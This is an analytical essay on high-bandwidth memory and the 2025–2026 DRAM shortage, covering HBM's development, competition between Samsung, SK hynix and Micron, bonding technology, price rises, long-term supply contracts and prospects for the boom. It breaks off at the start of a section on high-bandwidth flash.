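HBM began as an attempt to limit the power that graphics memory used. For years, graphics cards had gained bandwidth by running their memory faster and adding more memory chips, both of which used more electricity. According to KitGuru's *AMD started to work on HBM technology nearly a decade ago*, a team under Joe Macri at ATI, a graphics company that AMD bought in 2006, proposed in 2006 or 2007 to use many slow connections instead of a few fast ones. From 2007, AMD tested interposers with its existing graphics chips.

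Korea JoongAng Daily's *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* (2025) says AMD's motive was to win a larger share of the gaming card market. KitGuru adds that ATI and Nvidia planned to sell graphics processors for scientific computing, where programs need a lot of memory. Neither source mentions AI as a reason, and AI processors did not yet exist as a product.

Hynix joined AMD on the HBM project in 2010. It had recently come out of five years under its creditors' management and was barely profitable, and by late 2011 it was losing money again. Some people inside the company doubted that it should continue with HBM. AMD was also short of money and had four chief executives during the project. The work sped up after SK Group bought Hynix in 2012. The partners took HBM to JEDEC, which published it as an open standard in October 2013, and SK hynix released its first HBM stack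 that December.

AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, the first graphics card with HBM, came out in June 2015. Its four stacks supplied 512 GB a second but held only 4 GB in all. It sold poorly, which the Korea JoongAng Daily attributes to the high cost of HBM. Gamers already had a cheaper memory that was good enough, so HBM's first market resembled the one that XPoint failed to win.

Micron had backed a rival design, the Hybrid Memory Cube, which it developed with Samsung and announced in 2011. It was also a stack of DRAM chips with vias, but its bottom chip contained the whole memory controller and exchanged packets of data with the processor over a few very fast links. It needed no interposer. A cube with four links could carry up to 240 GB a second in total, or 120 in each direction, slightly less than the 128 of the first HBM stack. Short reads used only a third to a half of the cube's capacity,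 because every packet also carried addresses and other overhead.

Hynix preferred HBM to the Hybrid Memory Cube because a processor could operate HBM much like conventional DRAM. The cube also never became a JEDEC standard, a key reason it failed according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. Fujitsu used the cube in a supercomputer, but few others did. In 2016 a Micron engineer was still telling the Hot Chips conference that the cube would beat HBM. Two years later Micron dropped it and moved to HBM, well behind its Korean rivals.

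### Samsung's lead and the years of doubt

SK hynix led for only about six months after the Fury X. Samsung began mass production of HBM2 in January 2016, and that April Nvidia launched the Tesla P100, which used Samsung's stacks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the P100 the first graphics processor for AI. In 2017 AMD and Intel also bought HBM2 from Samsung. SK hynix had tried several ambitious techniques at once to make its HBM2 faster, and struggled to pass its main customers' quality tests.

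Around 2016 Broadcom, which was helping Google design the second version of its AI processor, offered to buy HBM2 only from Samsung if Samsung could meet all the demand. TSMC of Taiwan was to make the processor. When faults appeared that seemed to involve the memory, TSMC refused to let a Samsung engineer into its plant, and each company blamed the other. A source told the Korea JoongAng Daily that such disputes could cause delays of up to six months.

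AI companies were already buying HBM in 2017, and Samsung was winning most of their orders, but it came to doubt that HBM was worth the trouble. HBM was hard to make, and Samsung thought the orders were too small, since Google used its processors only internally and Nvidia's sales were still low. SK hynix, which was losing the orders, moved executives out of its HBM business, and its staff saw the HBM team as a bad posting.

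In an interview published by SK hynix, Myeong-jae Park, its head of HBM design, recalled that people in the late 2010s openly described the department as "off the beaten path". Customers thought HBM was faster than they needed. Park said the company kept going because it believed uses would appear once the product was good enough. In a later article, SK hynix added that it had built up too much expertise to abandon HBM.

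The two versions agree about the bad years but differ about who deserves credit. SK hynix starts the story in 2009, with its own decision to work on through-silicon vias, and does not mention AMD. The Korea JoongAng Daily starts with AMD in 2007 and says Hynix joined as a partner three years later. A KitGuru article from 2015, long before HBM became valuable, supports the newspaper's account. SK hynix also says little about Samsung's lead in HBM2, and describes its own failed quality tests only as difficulties in development.

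SK hynix's explanation of why it persisted is also hard to test, because companies that persist with failures seldom publish histories of them. Intel had similar beliefs about XPoint and lost billions. Expertise is a poor reason to continue with a product nobody wants, unless the expertise would be expensive to rebuild and there is a fair chance of needing it. HBM met these conditions better than XPoint, since it already had a standard, several customers and cells that improved with every generation of ordinary DRAM.

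SK hynix formed a team from several departments for HBM2E and adopted moulded underfill for that generation. It began mass production of HBM2E in July 2020 and of HBM3 in June 2022. The HBM3 went into Nvidia's H100, which became the standard processor for training and running language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. JPMorgan put 2024 HBM market shares at 55% for SK hynix, 40% for Samsung and 5% for Micron.

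The money for all this came from ordinary DRAM, from AMD's graphics business and, after 2012, from a corporate group willing to wait for returns. AI buyers did not pay for the basic design, the standard or moulded underfill, but they may have kept HBM in production between 2016 and 2020, when they were among its few regular customers.

### What the boom changed

Park said competition among AI companies had forced SK hynix to develop HBM faster, and the announcements suggest that development did speed up. SK hynix introduced HBM3E in August 2023, four months after its 12-layer HBM3, and supplied the first samples of 12-layer HBM4 in March 2025. Samsung sent out HBM4E samples in May 2026.

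The pace of mass production changed much less. SK hynix started mass-producing HBM2E in July 2020, HBM3 in June 2022 and HBM3E in March 2024, and Samsung began commercial shipments of HBM4 in February 2026. The gaps are 23, 21 and 23 months, and the first ended before ChatGPT was released. Mass production will match the yearly pace that people in the industry talk about only if HBM4E follows early in 2027.

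The boom changed the competition between makers more clearly. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives these shares of HBM revenue.

| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron | SK hynix's lead over Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 49 points |
| Third, 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% | 33 points |
| Fourth, 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% | 35 points |
| First, 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 37 points |
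| Second, 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 17 points |

Buyers cannot switch HBM suppliers as easily as DDR5 suppliers. Each maker's stacks must pass the customer's own tests, a process called qualification, and a maker that fails or is late sells almost nothing to that customer. The first maker to qualify therefore has a strong position, but only until the next generation.

Samsung used HBM4 to catch up. According to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, Samsung built its stacks from a newer generation of DRAM than its rivals did, which was a risk because new processes produce more faulty chips at first. Its HBM4 runs reliably at 11.7 gigabits a second per connection, compared with 8 in the standard, and each stack delivers about 3,000 GB a second. With eight such stacks, the maximum speed for one user of the 40 GB model described earlier would rise from about 410 tokens a second to about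 600.

SK hynix meanwhile had trouble with the timing of HBM4's data signals. TrendForce found that this delayed qualification and pushed full production into the third quarter of 2026 (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Nvidia also changed the schedule of its Rubin processor, which uses HBM4. HBM3E still brought in most HBM revenue in the second quarter, though Wang (2026) expected the market to move to HBM4 in the second half (*Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race*).

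Samsung forecast in July that its HBM4 sales would more than triple in the third quarter (Chen, 2026, *Samsung sees tripled HBM4 sales in 3Q26*). The brokerage Bernstein later estimated from regional export statistics that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix in that quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two companies were already nearly level in the second quarter, with Samsung at about $6.5 billion and SK hynix at about $6.8 billion. Counterpoint's market shares, however, put SK hynix's second-quarter sales 50% above Samsung's. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares would still leave SK hynix about 25% ahead in the third quarter. Samsung has clearly gained a lot of ground, but whether it leads depends on how sales are estimated.

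Some of the new money went to toolmakers. The Korean company Hanmi had specialised in machines that bond HBM chips with heat and pressure while larger rivals ignored the market, and until late 2024 it was SK hynix's only supplier of them. SK hynix then placed a large order with Hanmi's competitor Hanwha, reportedly at a higher price. Patel and colleagues report that Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's factories in April 2025, which could have stopped production within months. The engineers came back after SK hynix placed another small order with Hanmi. Several other toolmakers are now improving their own HBM bonding machines.

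### Base dies to order

Up to and including HBM3E, memory makers produced the base die in their own DRAM factories, where transistors are cheap but slow. HBM4 has twice as many connections, and memory makers have begun to use processor factories for its base die. SK hynix has its base die made by an outside foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Samsung uses its own foundry's 4-nanometre process, an advantage neither rival has.

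A better base die can also do more than pass data along. In a June 2026 interview, *Q&A with Micron's VP and GM of Memory* (Cutress, 2026), Praveen Vaidyanathan, who runs Micron's cloud memory products, described the JEDEC standard as a common platform that helps new memory to spread, and on which makers are free to go faster. Some customers want more than the standard offers. So far they have asked for extra functions inside the base die, rather than stacks of a different size or height. The base die could do calculations, for example, or it could hold the processor's memory controller, which would free space on the processor.

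Custom base dies change the business of selling memory because only the largest buyers can justify the design cost. If a design cost $50 million, it would add $50 to each stack over a million stacks, but $500 over 100,000. At present, the buyers large enough are AI companies. Nvidia is by far the largest buyer of HBM, followed by Broadcom, which designs processors with Google and others, and Amazon now buys HBM directly from the makers. *HBM der Zukunft* (Rißka, 2026) reports that the three memory makers were already discussing custom versions of HBM5 at Hot Chips.

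A custom stack is harder for a customer to replace with a competitor's, which should protect the maker's price in a mild slump. In a severe slump, it could leave the maker worse off than a standard product would, because the maker can sell surplus DDR5 to anybody at some price but can sell a stack with one company's base die only to that company.

### Hybrid bonding and the height limit

Hybrid bonding would get rid of the solder bumps. The factory polishes two chips until they are almost perfectly flat, lays one on the other so that their copper pads and surrounding insulator touch, and joins them with heat and pressure. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) reports about 14,000 connections per square millimetre with this method, compared with roughly 1,500 for stacking with through-silicon vias. AMD uses it in large volumes to put extra SRAM on processors,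 and Intel began shipping a server processor with it in the first half of 2026.

HBM does not need so many connections. Patel and colleagues explain that it would benefit mainly from removing the gaps between chips, which leaves room for more layers. JEDEC limited stacks to a height of 720 micrometres up to and including HBM3E. Under that limit, sixteen DRAM chips and a base die would have had an average of about 42 micrometres each, including the gaps, which is thinner than most human hairs.

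For HBM4, JEDEC raised the limit to 775 micrometres, or about 46 micrometres per chip. Patel and colleagues reported this decision in August 2025, though Tom's Hardware dates it to 2026. Sixteen layers now fit with ordinary solder bumps, so the makers have lost their most urgent reason to replace the bumps.

The new limit is the thickness of a standard silicon wafer. A processor cut from such a wafer can be no thicker, and a taller stack beside it would keep the cooling plate from lying flat on both. The industry is still discussing 825 to 900 micrometres for stacks of 20 layers. At 900, each chip would have about 43 micrometres of height, close to what a 16-layer stack allows today. To match the taller stack, the processor would have to be thicker, which current factory equipment cannot handle, or the package would have to raise it, which would lengthen the wires.

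Samsung said in May 2025 that it would use hybrid bonding for HBM4. In August 2026, SK hynix's Jaesik Lee told Hot Chips that the technique would not be ready even for HBM4E (Tom's Hardware, *Hot Chips 2026*, 2026), which leaves HBM5 as the earliest generation that could use it. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that its use in HBM5 is also in doubt because of cost, heat and the difficulty of controlling the process. For example, polishing can leave the copper pads slightly hollow, a fault called dishing, so that they do not touch.

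HBM is harder to bond this way than most products. Factories get their best results by bonding two whole wafers and then cutting them into chips, but any faulty chip then ruins the good one bonded to it. HBM makers want to test chips first and use only the good ones, which means bonding them one at a time, up to sixteen in a row. Patel and colleagues say that bonding even two layers chip by chip is difficult and expensive.

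Engineers have good reasons to keep developing direct bonding. Chips become harder to cool as stacks grow, because thinner chips contain proportionally more oxide, which conducts heat badly, and faster connections produce more heat in the same area. Micron expects direct bonding to help with this. *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM* (Wang, 2026) reports that people in the industry thought the near-term case for it had weakened but the long-term case had not. SK hynix has reportedly ordered one production system for about $15 million, a very small sum for a company of its size.

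High demand probably contributed to the delay. Customers wanted every good stack that the makers could produce, so a method that would ruin more of them at first was unattractive, and changing the height rule cost far less than changing the factory. The boom has paid for many stacks joined by improved versions of the older methods, but it has not yet brought the replacement method into production.

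### Who would buy HBM without AI?

Before the boom, a few makers of graphics cards, supercomputers and specialised chips bought HBM. Fujitsu and NEC used it in processors for scientific computing, and Intel put it in reprogrammable chips. In 2017 these customers and the early AI buyers were too few to convince Samsung, the market leader, that the market for HBM was large enough. AMD used HBM in its gaming cards but later returned to ordinary graphics memory.

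HBM would become cheaper in a slump, but if it needs three times as much silicon as DDR5, plus a base die, bonding and an interposer, it will always cost several times as much per gigabyte to make. A cheaper interface could bring in more buyers. In July 2026 JEDEC published the SPHBM4 standard, which keeps HBM4's DRAM stacks but replaces its 2,048 connections with 512 faster ones, so the stack no longer needs a silicon interposer. This might suit network equipment and some servers, but its most obvious customers are also AI companies.

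AI services would still need HBM after a fall in spending, because all the leading AI processors use it and operators would have to run and replace the ones they own. Sales would probably shrink to a level well above that of 2017 but too low to keep the factories running at full capacity.

HBM factories could also make other kinds of memory. According to TrendForce, SK hynix moved some of its capacity to DDR5 and to the low-power memory used in phones when qualification of its HBM4 was delayed in 2026. That is good evidence that an HBM line can make ordinary DRAM, though it happened while ordinary DRAM was scarce and expensive. In a slump, switching would make matters worse, because a wafer yields about three times as many gigabytes of DDR5 as of HBM, so makers leaving HBM would flood the market for ordinary memory.

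If demand for high-bandwidth memory fell, the machines that make vias and bond stacks would be used less. Server modules made of stacked DRAM chips have used vias since 2011, but they sell in much smaller numbers. High-bandwidth flash would need similar machines, but its main customers would also be AI companies.

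## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

While the makers of HBM competed for Nvidia's orders, ordinary memory became about five times as expensive in a year. DRAM makers took in nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $41 billion a year earlier, though they shipped only slightly more memory. The shortage has brought the industry far more money than any earlier boom, and the makers are spending mostly on producing more of the chips they already sell.

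### How much prices rose

Counterpoint put third-quarter DRAM revenue 369% above the year before, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Shipments, measured in bits, rose by only about 4%, but it is unclear over what period. TechRadar describes the 4% as growth in the quarter, while a Chinese news report on the same figures, 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), lists it beside the yearly growth in revenue. If it is the yearly figure, the average price rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04). Even if shipments had grown by 20% over the year, the price would have risen to 3.9 times that level.

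Counterpoint's average price was $1.90 a gigabit, or about $15 a gigabyte. Server memory cost about $1 a gigabit at the peak of the 2018 boom. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, which is $24 a gigabyte. Counterpoint's average is lower, probably in part because many large buyers have contracts that cap what they pay. In October 2026 an 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) chip of the previous standard, DDR4, cost $27.50, more than a gigabyte of DDR5.

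TrendForce's figures show the same rise quarter by quarter. The table draws on TrendForce (2025) and on reports of its later releases, most recently Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The shares for the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from the second quarter's growth rates. The last column gives TrendForce's forecast of each quarter's contract prices for ordinary DRAM, excluding HBM.

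| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron | Forecast price rise in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $41.4 billion | 32.6% | 33.2% | 25.7% | – |
| Fourth, 2025 | $53.6 billion | 36.0% | 32.1% | 22.4% | 45–50% |
| First, 2026 | $97.0 billion | 38.5% | 28.8% | 22.4% | 90–95% |
| Second, 2026 | $154.7 billion | 39.4% | 24.9% | 23.3% | 58–63% |
| Third, 2026 | $192.6 billion | 37.8% | 28.7% | 20.6% | 13–18% |
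| Fourth, 2026 | – | – | – | – | 10–15% |

Compounding the midpoints of the four forecasts up to the third quarter of 2026 gives a 5.3-fold rise, close to the 5.5-fold rise in the price of the DDR5 chip.

SK hynix began the period as the largest DRAM maker because it led in HBM. Its average price then rose less than its rivals' because HBM made up a larger part of its shipments (Evertiq, *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand*, 2026), and HBM contract prices change less from quarter to quarter than those for ordinary DRAM (Evertiq's report on the end of 2025, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix's market share had fallen by eight points. It recovered half of that in the third quarter, when it sharply raised its prices for cloud companies.

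### How AI made ordinary memory scarce

HBM and ordinary DRAM start from the same wafers, and a gigabyte of HBM needs about three times as much silicon. Suppose that a maker has 100 wafers, each of which would yield one unit of ordinary DRAM, and moves 20 of them to HBM. It now produces

80 + (20 ÷ 3) ≈ 86.7 units

so its total output falls by about 13%. Buyers of ordinary DRAM lose more, because they now have 80 units where they had 100. If s is the share of wafers that go to HBM and r is the ratio of silicon per bit, the total falls by s × (1 − 1/r). With a ratio of 4, towards which HBM may be heading, the same 20 wafers would cost the maker 15% of its output.

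It is realistic to assume, as the example does, that HBM takes a fifth of wafers. Bernstein's estimates for Samsung and SK hynix, with an allowance for Micron, put HBM sales at roughly $20 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about a tenth of DRAM revenue. HBM makes up 7.7% of the bits in the example, so it would bring in a tenth of the revenue if it sold for about a third more per bit than the average.

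But HBM cannot explain most of the price rise in 2026. Counterpoint found that HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue rose by 500% for DDR memory and by nearly 400% for LPDDR, the low-power type used in phones. Counterpoint attributes much of this to AI agents, which run programs and use other software. These tasks run on ordinary processors (CPUs), which use ordinary memory. AI data centres used to have about four graphics processors for every CPU. They now have about two, and the ratio is moving towards one. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, each CPU has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

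AI companies have also begun to buy the memory that phones use. According to *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket* (Roytburg, 2026), Nvidia planned to put this memory, called LPDDR5, in some of its processors by the end of 2026 because it uses less power than server memory. Nvidia therefore now bids against Apple and the makers of Android phones. Roytburg cites Jefferies analysts who estimate that servers take 60% to 70% of all memory, up from about 30% before the AI boom.

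A fairly small shortfall can raise prices this much because buyers find it hard to do without memory. If doubling the price cuts purchases by only 13%, a 4.5-fold rise cuts them by 26%. If shipments still grew by 4%, buyers would have wanted about 40% more memory at the old price than a year earlier (1.04 ÷ 0.74). Irwin and Klenow, studying DRAM up to 1992, assumed that a 1% price cut raises sales by 1.8%. If buyers were still that sensitive to price, demand at the old price would have had to grow more than 15-fold in a year to produce the same rise in prices and shipments. Today's buyers must be much less sensitive, at least in the short run.

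Some of the demand comes from stockpiling. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) reports that server buyers are building up inventory quickly so that missing parts don't delay assembly. PC makers kept buying in late 2026, even though expensive memory was hurting their sales, because they expected 2027 to be worse. Buyers also stockpiled in 2021, then stopped ordering once they felt they had enough.

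The price rise has also changed which memory is more profitable to make. In May 2026, Roytburg described HBM as the most profitable type. By October, HBM4 was heading towards $4 a gigabit, according to Counterpoint. The silicon needed for one gigabit of HBM4 could make about three gigabits of ordinary DRAM, which would sell for about $5.70 at the average price. HBM also costs more to stack and test. TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, and only the top of that range comes close to $5.70. Makers still have reasons to honour their HBM commitments, since Nvidia and Google are customers for other memory too, but an additional wafer currently earns more as ordinary DRAM.

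### Why output barely grew

A memory maker can increase output by building a factory or, more quickly, by fitting more bits onto each wafer. In *Memory Mania*, Patel and colleagues report that a wafer made with Samsung's newest DRAM process, 1c, yields about 70% more bits than one made with 1a, its process from two generations earlier. A maker that moved a fifth of its wafers from 1a to 1c would gain 14% in output, about as much as it would lose by moving another fifth to HBM.

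The gain in bits per wafer takes time. If 90% of chips work on the old process but only 55% work on the new one at first, a new wafer yields just 4% more good bits (1.7 × 55 ÷ 90 = 1.04). The line also produces nothing while engineers change its machines. Patel and colleagues add that a memory factory runs at about 95% of capacity in a boom, so it has almost no idle equipment to switch on.

New factories take years because the steps follow one another. The company has to build the factory and its cleanrooms, install and adjust the machines, find the causes of faulty chips, and then pass its customers' tests. Counterpoint expects the main new factories to begin production in 2028, and Roytburg reports that volume production at Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and Kioxia is due in late 2027 or 2028. To be ready for the present shortage, the makers would have had to start in about 2023, when they were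 losing billions and cutting investment. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who has followed the industry since the 1980s, told Roytburg about a memory executive who was waiting for that slump to end before breaking ground. Shih thought the right time to start had been three years earlier.

Supply forecasts disagree. TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter of 2026 as makers add capacity and move to newer processes. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two or three quarters. Factories running at full capacity are unlikely to lose a third of their output without an accident. The sources may have meant the memory left for buyers without long-term contracts, in which case both forecasts could be right.

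Flash is also scarce because makers are putting most of their capital spending into DRAM and HBM, which limits new flash capacity, according to DRAMeXchange. Even so, demand for drives in AI servers raised Samsung's flash revenue by 71% in the second quarter of 2026, to $23 billion.

### Where the money went

Sandisk, which makes flash but no DRAM, is a useful comparison with Micron because the two companies' revenue grew at almost the same rate. Sandisk's revenue in the quarter to 3 July was $8.97 billion, 372% more than a year earlier, while the cost of the goods it sold fell by 1%, according to the *Form 8-K* it filed in August 2026.

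| Latest quarter, compared with a year earlier | Revenue | Research spending | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron (to September 2026) | +379% | +83% | 3.5% |
| Sandisk (to July 2026) | +372% | +22% | 3.9% |

If revenue growth is divided into 10% steps, Sandisk's research spending rose by about 1.2% per step and Micron's by about 3.7%. Dubois and colleagues found 2.5% more new treatments when a drug market was 10% larger. The comparison is rough because research spending and new products are different measures, and because a drug company can expect its larger market to last. The memory figures are about what one would expect from companies that regard much of their new revenue as temporary.

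Far more money goes into factories than into research. Micron planned to spend $25 billion on plant and equipment in the first half of its 2027 financial year, six or seven times what it would spend on research at its latest rate. Sandisk's capital spending is harder to judge because it makes its chips in joint factories with Kioxia, and those factories lease part of their equipment. Sandisk also bought back about $4.5 billion of its shares in roughly the three months after its board first approved repurchases in April 2026, more than three times its research spending for the whole year. In August the board approved another $14 billion.

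Neither company's income statement separates research on new kinds of memory from research on the next version of an existing chip, which probably gets most of the money. Sandisk (2026) writes in its *Form 10-K* that it is exploring several kinds of storage-class memory, but its research focuses mainly on flash and on making it cheaply.

The boom can help a new design only so much, because development takes years. Toshiba took eight years to go from its first paper on 3D flash to a product. If the shortage ends when the new factories open in 2028, a company that starts work on a new memory cell in 2026 will probably not have a product in time. Products that were nearly ready in 2025 can sell at the high prices, while earlier-stage projects benefit mainly from the extra money for development.

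### Three to five years of guaranteed sales

Memory makers used to agree prices with large customers every few months. In 2026 the largest AI and cloud companies signed agreements for three to five years, and makers have committed up to 70% of their capacity to such deals, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). Buyers and makers are bound to a set volume, and many agreements also limit how far the price can move. TrendForce estimates that price ceilings apply to nearly half of the DRAM volume customers buy, and that this is one reason price rises slowed in late 2026.

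Sandisk's agreements are the best documented. By April 2026 it had signed five, which combine fixed and variable prices. MarketBeat reports from the company's investor call that three of them set a minimum revenue of about $42 billion, and that the five had financial guarantees of more than $11 billion. Some of the guarantees are prepayments, and others are instruments managed by outside financial institutions. By August there were ten agreements with eight customers, worth at least $93.9 billion at the lowest permitted prices, according to Pulse 2.0. That is more than four times Sandisk's revenue for its 2026 financial year. Sandisk expects the agreements to take more than half of its output, measured in bits, in its 2027 financial year and about two-thirds in 2028.

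Sandisk has received little of this money so far. Pulse 2.0 reports that on 3 July the company had $59.8 billion of contracted future sales, of which it had recorded only $1.1 billion as contract liabilities, meaning money received or due before delivery. The $59.8 billion is less than the $93.9 billion total probably because Sandisk signed some of the agreements after that date. Guarantees on the first five agreements came to $11 billion, which is at most about a quarter of their minimum revenue, since three of them alone account for $42 billion.

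The size of the guarantee largely determines whether a buyer would leave. Suppose a buyer agrees to take 100 million gigabytes a year for three years at no less than $10 each. The contract is worth at least $3 billion, and the buyer provides a guarantee of $750 million. After one year the market price falls to $5. If the buyer stays, it overpays by $5 on each of the remaining 200 million gigabytes, or $1 billion in total. If it leaves, it loses the guarantee but saves $250 million overall, before any damages a court might award. If the price falls only after two years, 100 million gigabytes remain, the overpayment is $500 million, and the buyer does better to stay. The maker is therefore most at risk from a deep fall in prices early in the contract.

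Sandisk warns in its Form 10-K that the guarantees may not fully replace the lost revenue, depending partly on when a customer stops buying, and that it might have to resell the chips for less or be unable to resell them. Large cloud companies would probably honour most of their contracts, because they can afford to and will need memory again, but a young AI company that had run out of money could not pay. Sandisk could also owe damages if it failed to deliver, and it cannot sell the promised chips to a higher bidder.

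Sandisk had good reasons to accept these terms. Under its agreements with Kioxia, it pays half of the fixed costs of their joint factories whether or not it orders any chips. In its 2025 financial year, only months before the shortage, it was still taking charges of $75 million for unused capacity and $24 million for inventory that had lost value.

TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) suggests that long-term agreements could make prices less volatile. They would steady the makers' income, but they might make prices in the rest of the market swing further. For example, if makers sell 70 of their 100 units under contract and every customer's needs fall by 15%, contract buyers need only 59.5 units but still have to take 70. The other buyers need 25.5 units, and the makers have 30 to sell them. If the contract buyers resell their 10.5 surplus units, the rest of the market has 40.5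 units for 25.5 units of demand. In a shortage, buyers without contracts have to share whatever remains after the contracts are filled, which could push their prices up further.

### Buyers without contracts

Phone and computer makers have been hurt most. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%, according to TechRadar, and in March 2026 Jefferies forecast that phone shipments would fall by 31% over the following twelve months. The cheapest 5G phones in India cost about 30% more in May than in the previous October, Sony raised the price of its PlayStation 5 by up to $150, and Apple warned investors that memory prices would reduce its profit margins. Samsung, which makes both memory and phones, had a record third-quarter operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, roughly $80 billion, while its phone business made a loss.

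Memory makers have been leaving the parts of the market that pay less. 蘇's *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (2026) describes how they are moving capacity from phone and PC memory to server memory. PC makers may receive less DRAM in 2027 than in 2026. Some PC brands wanted to save money by returning to GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, just as suppliers were cutting its production and starting to leave the market. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) reports that other buyers are choosing modules with less capacity.

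Sandisk's consumer revenue, mainly from memory cards and portable drives, fell 32% between the spring and summer quarters of 2026, while its data-centre revenue doubled. Consumer revenue was only 5% lower than a year earlier, but flash prices had risen so much that the amount of storage sold must have fallen much further.

Taiwan's smaller DRAM makers, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, have gained by producing older types of memory that the three leaders are abandoning. In the third quarter of 2026, Nanya's revenue rose by 60%, Winbond's by 49% and PSMC's revenue from its own consumer DRAM by 74%, compared with 19% at Samsung. The three Taiwanese companies were a minor part of the industry, and none has the research budget to develop a new kind of memory on its own.

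The shortage also affects other memory makers. Sandisk's data-centre drives contain DRAM as well as flash, and the company warns that without enough DRAM it might have to put its flash into less profitable products. In March 2026 it bought shares in Nanya, a DRAM maker.

AI companies now compete openly for memory that would otherwise go into consumer products. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the limited supply of DRAM sits in personal computers. After a backlash, he said people had taken the remark out of context. The competition could affect how well the memory industry gets through a slump, because phone and PC makers are the customers most likely to buy surplus memory. They have cut the memory in their products under pressure, and many would probably restore it if prices fell.

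### Is the boom nearly over?

Price rises have slowed from more than 90% a quarter to between 10% and 15%. At an event in Seoul on 18 November 2026, TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices would rise by 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second, and at most 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That would be a rise of 8% to 31% over the year. Less than two weeks earlier, TrendForce had expected price rises to speed up in the first quarter, according to TechRadar. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecast a 15% to 20% rise in flash prices for the fourth quarter of 2026. However, one widely followed flash price stayed flat in October after rising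 for 21 months.

Shih expects this boom to end as earlier ones did, with companies adding capacity while prices are high, the new factories all opening at about the same time, and prices crashing. He told Roytburg that this was the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude". Patel and colleagues agree that earlier memory booms ended within one or two years. In 1995 and 1996 alone, chip companies announced about 50 new factories. But Patel and colleagues expect this boom to last longer, because shrinking has slowed and DRAM makers now depend on new buildings to increase output. Most of those buildings are more than a year away.

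The case for a long boom rests on supply and is fairly strong until the end of 2027, but its assumption that AI companies will keep paying is weaker. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending would grow by half. For every $100 these companies spend in 2026, $47 would go to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. Their spending on memory would more than double while their spending on processors, buildings and power fell by about 10%. That is hard to believe, because memory is useful only with processors to read it. Either total spending will grow faster than TrendForce expected, or the cloud companies will buy less memory, or prices will be lower.

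Gartner (2026) expects a smaller rise. In August it forecast that memory revenue would grow from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, then by 28% to $1,076 billion in 2027. Its figure for 2026 was probably already too low. DRAM alone brought in $444 billion in the first nine months, and Samsung's share of the flash market implies flash sales of about $79 billion in the second quarter. If quarterly sales of both stopped growing after those periods, the year's total would still exceed $870 billion, even without counting the first quarter's flash.

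High prices also give AI companies a strong reason to use less memory. At October 2025 prices for DDR5 chips, 1.5 terabytes of DRAM for one CPU would have cost about $6,500. At September 2026 prices, it would cost about $36,000, so software that halved the requirement would save about $18,000 per CPU. Sandisk lists among its risks that new technology could quickly "reduce the storage required per unit of AI compute." AI companies used earlier memory savings to process longer texts, and cheaper answers also attract more use, but companies trying to cut spending may order less memory instead.

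Investors have usually reacted before profits peak, according to Patel and colleagues, so record earnings are weak evidence of how long the boom will last. Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence too. TechRadar found that almost nobody in the supply chain expected prices to fall, but that was also true in 1995 and early 2007, before prices fell.

If buyers are as insensitive to price as they appear from the 2026 figures, prices would fall as steeply as they rose. If demand at a given price dropped by 20% and output stayed the same, the price would fall by about two-thirds, assuming the same response to price as earlier. The DDR5 chip's price would have to fall by 82% to return to its October 2025 level. Micron was profitable even in the quarter to May 2025, before that year's rise. Memory makers could therefore survive a very large fall in price if they had not built too many factories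 or borrowed heavily on the assumption that 2026 prices would last.

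## High-bandwidth flash and other storage designs for AI

Memory makers put most of the boom's money into chips they already sold, but Sandisk and SK hynix are also developing a new product for AI called high-bandwidth flash (HBF). HBF is a stack of flash chips that sits beside the processor, as HBM does. It should hold about ten times as much data as HBM and transfer it at a similar speed. Nobody sells HBF yet, so every performance figure is a target or a simulation result.

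### How slow flash can deliver data quickly

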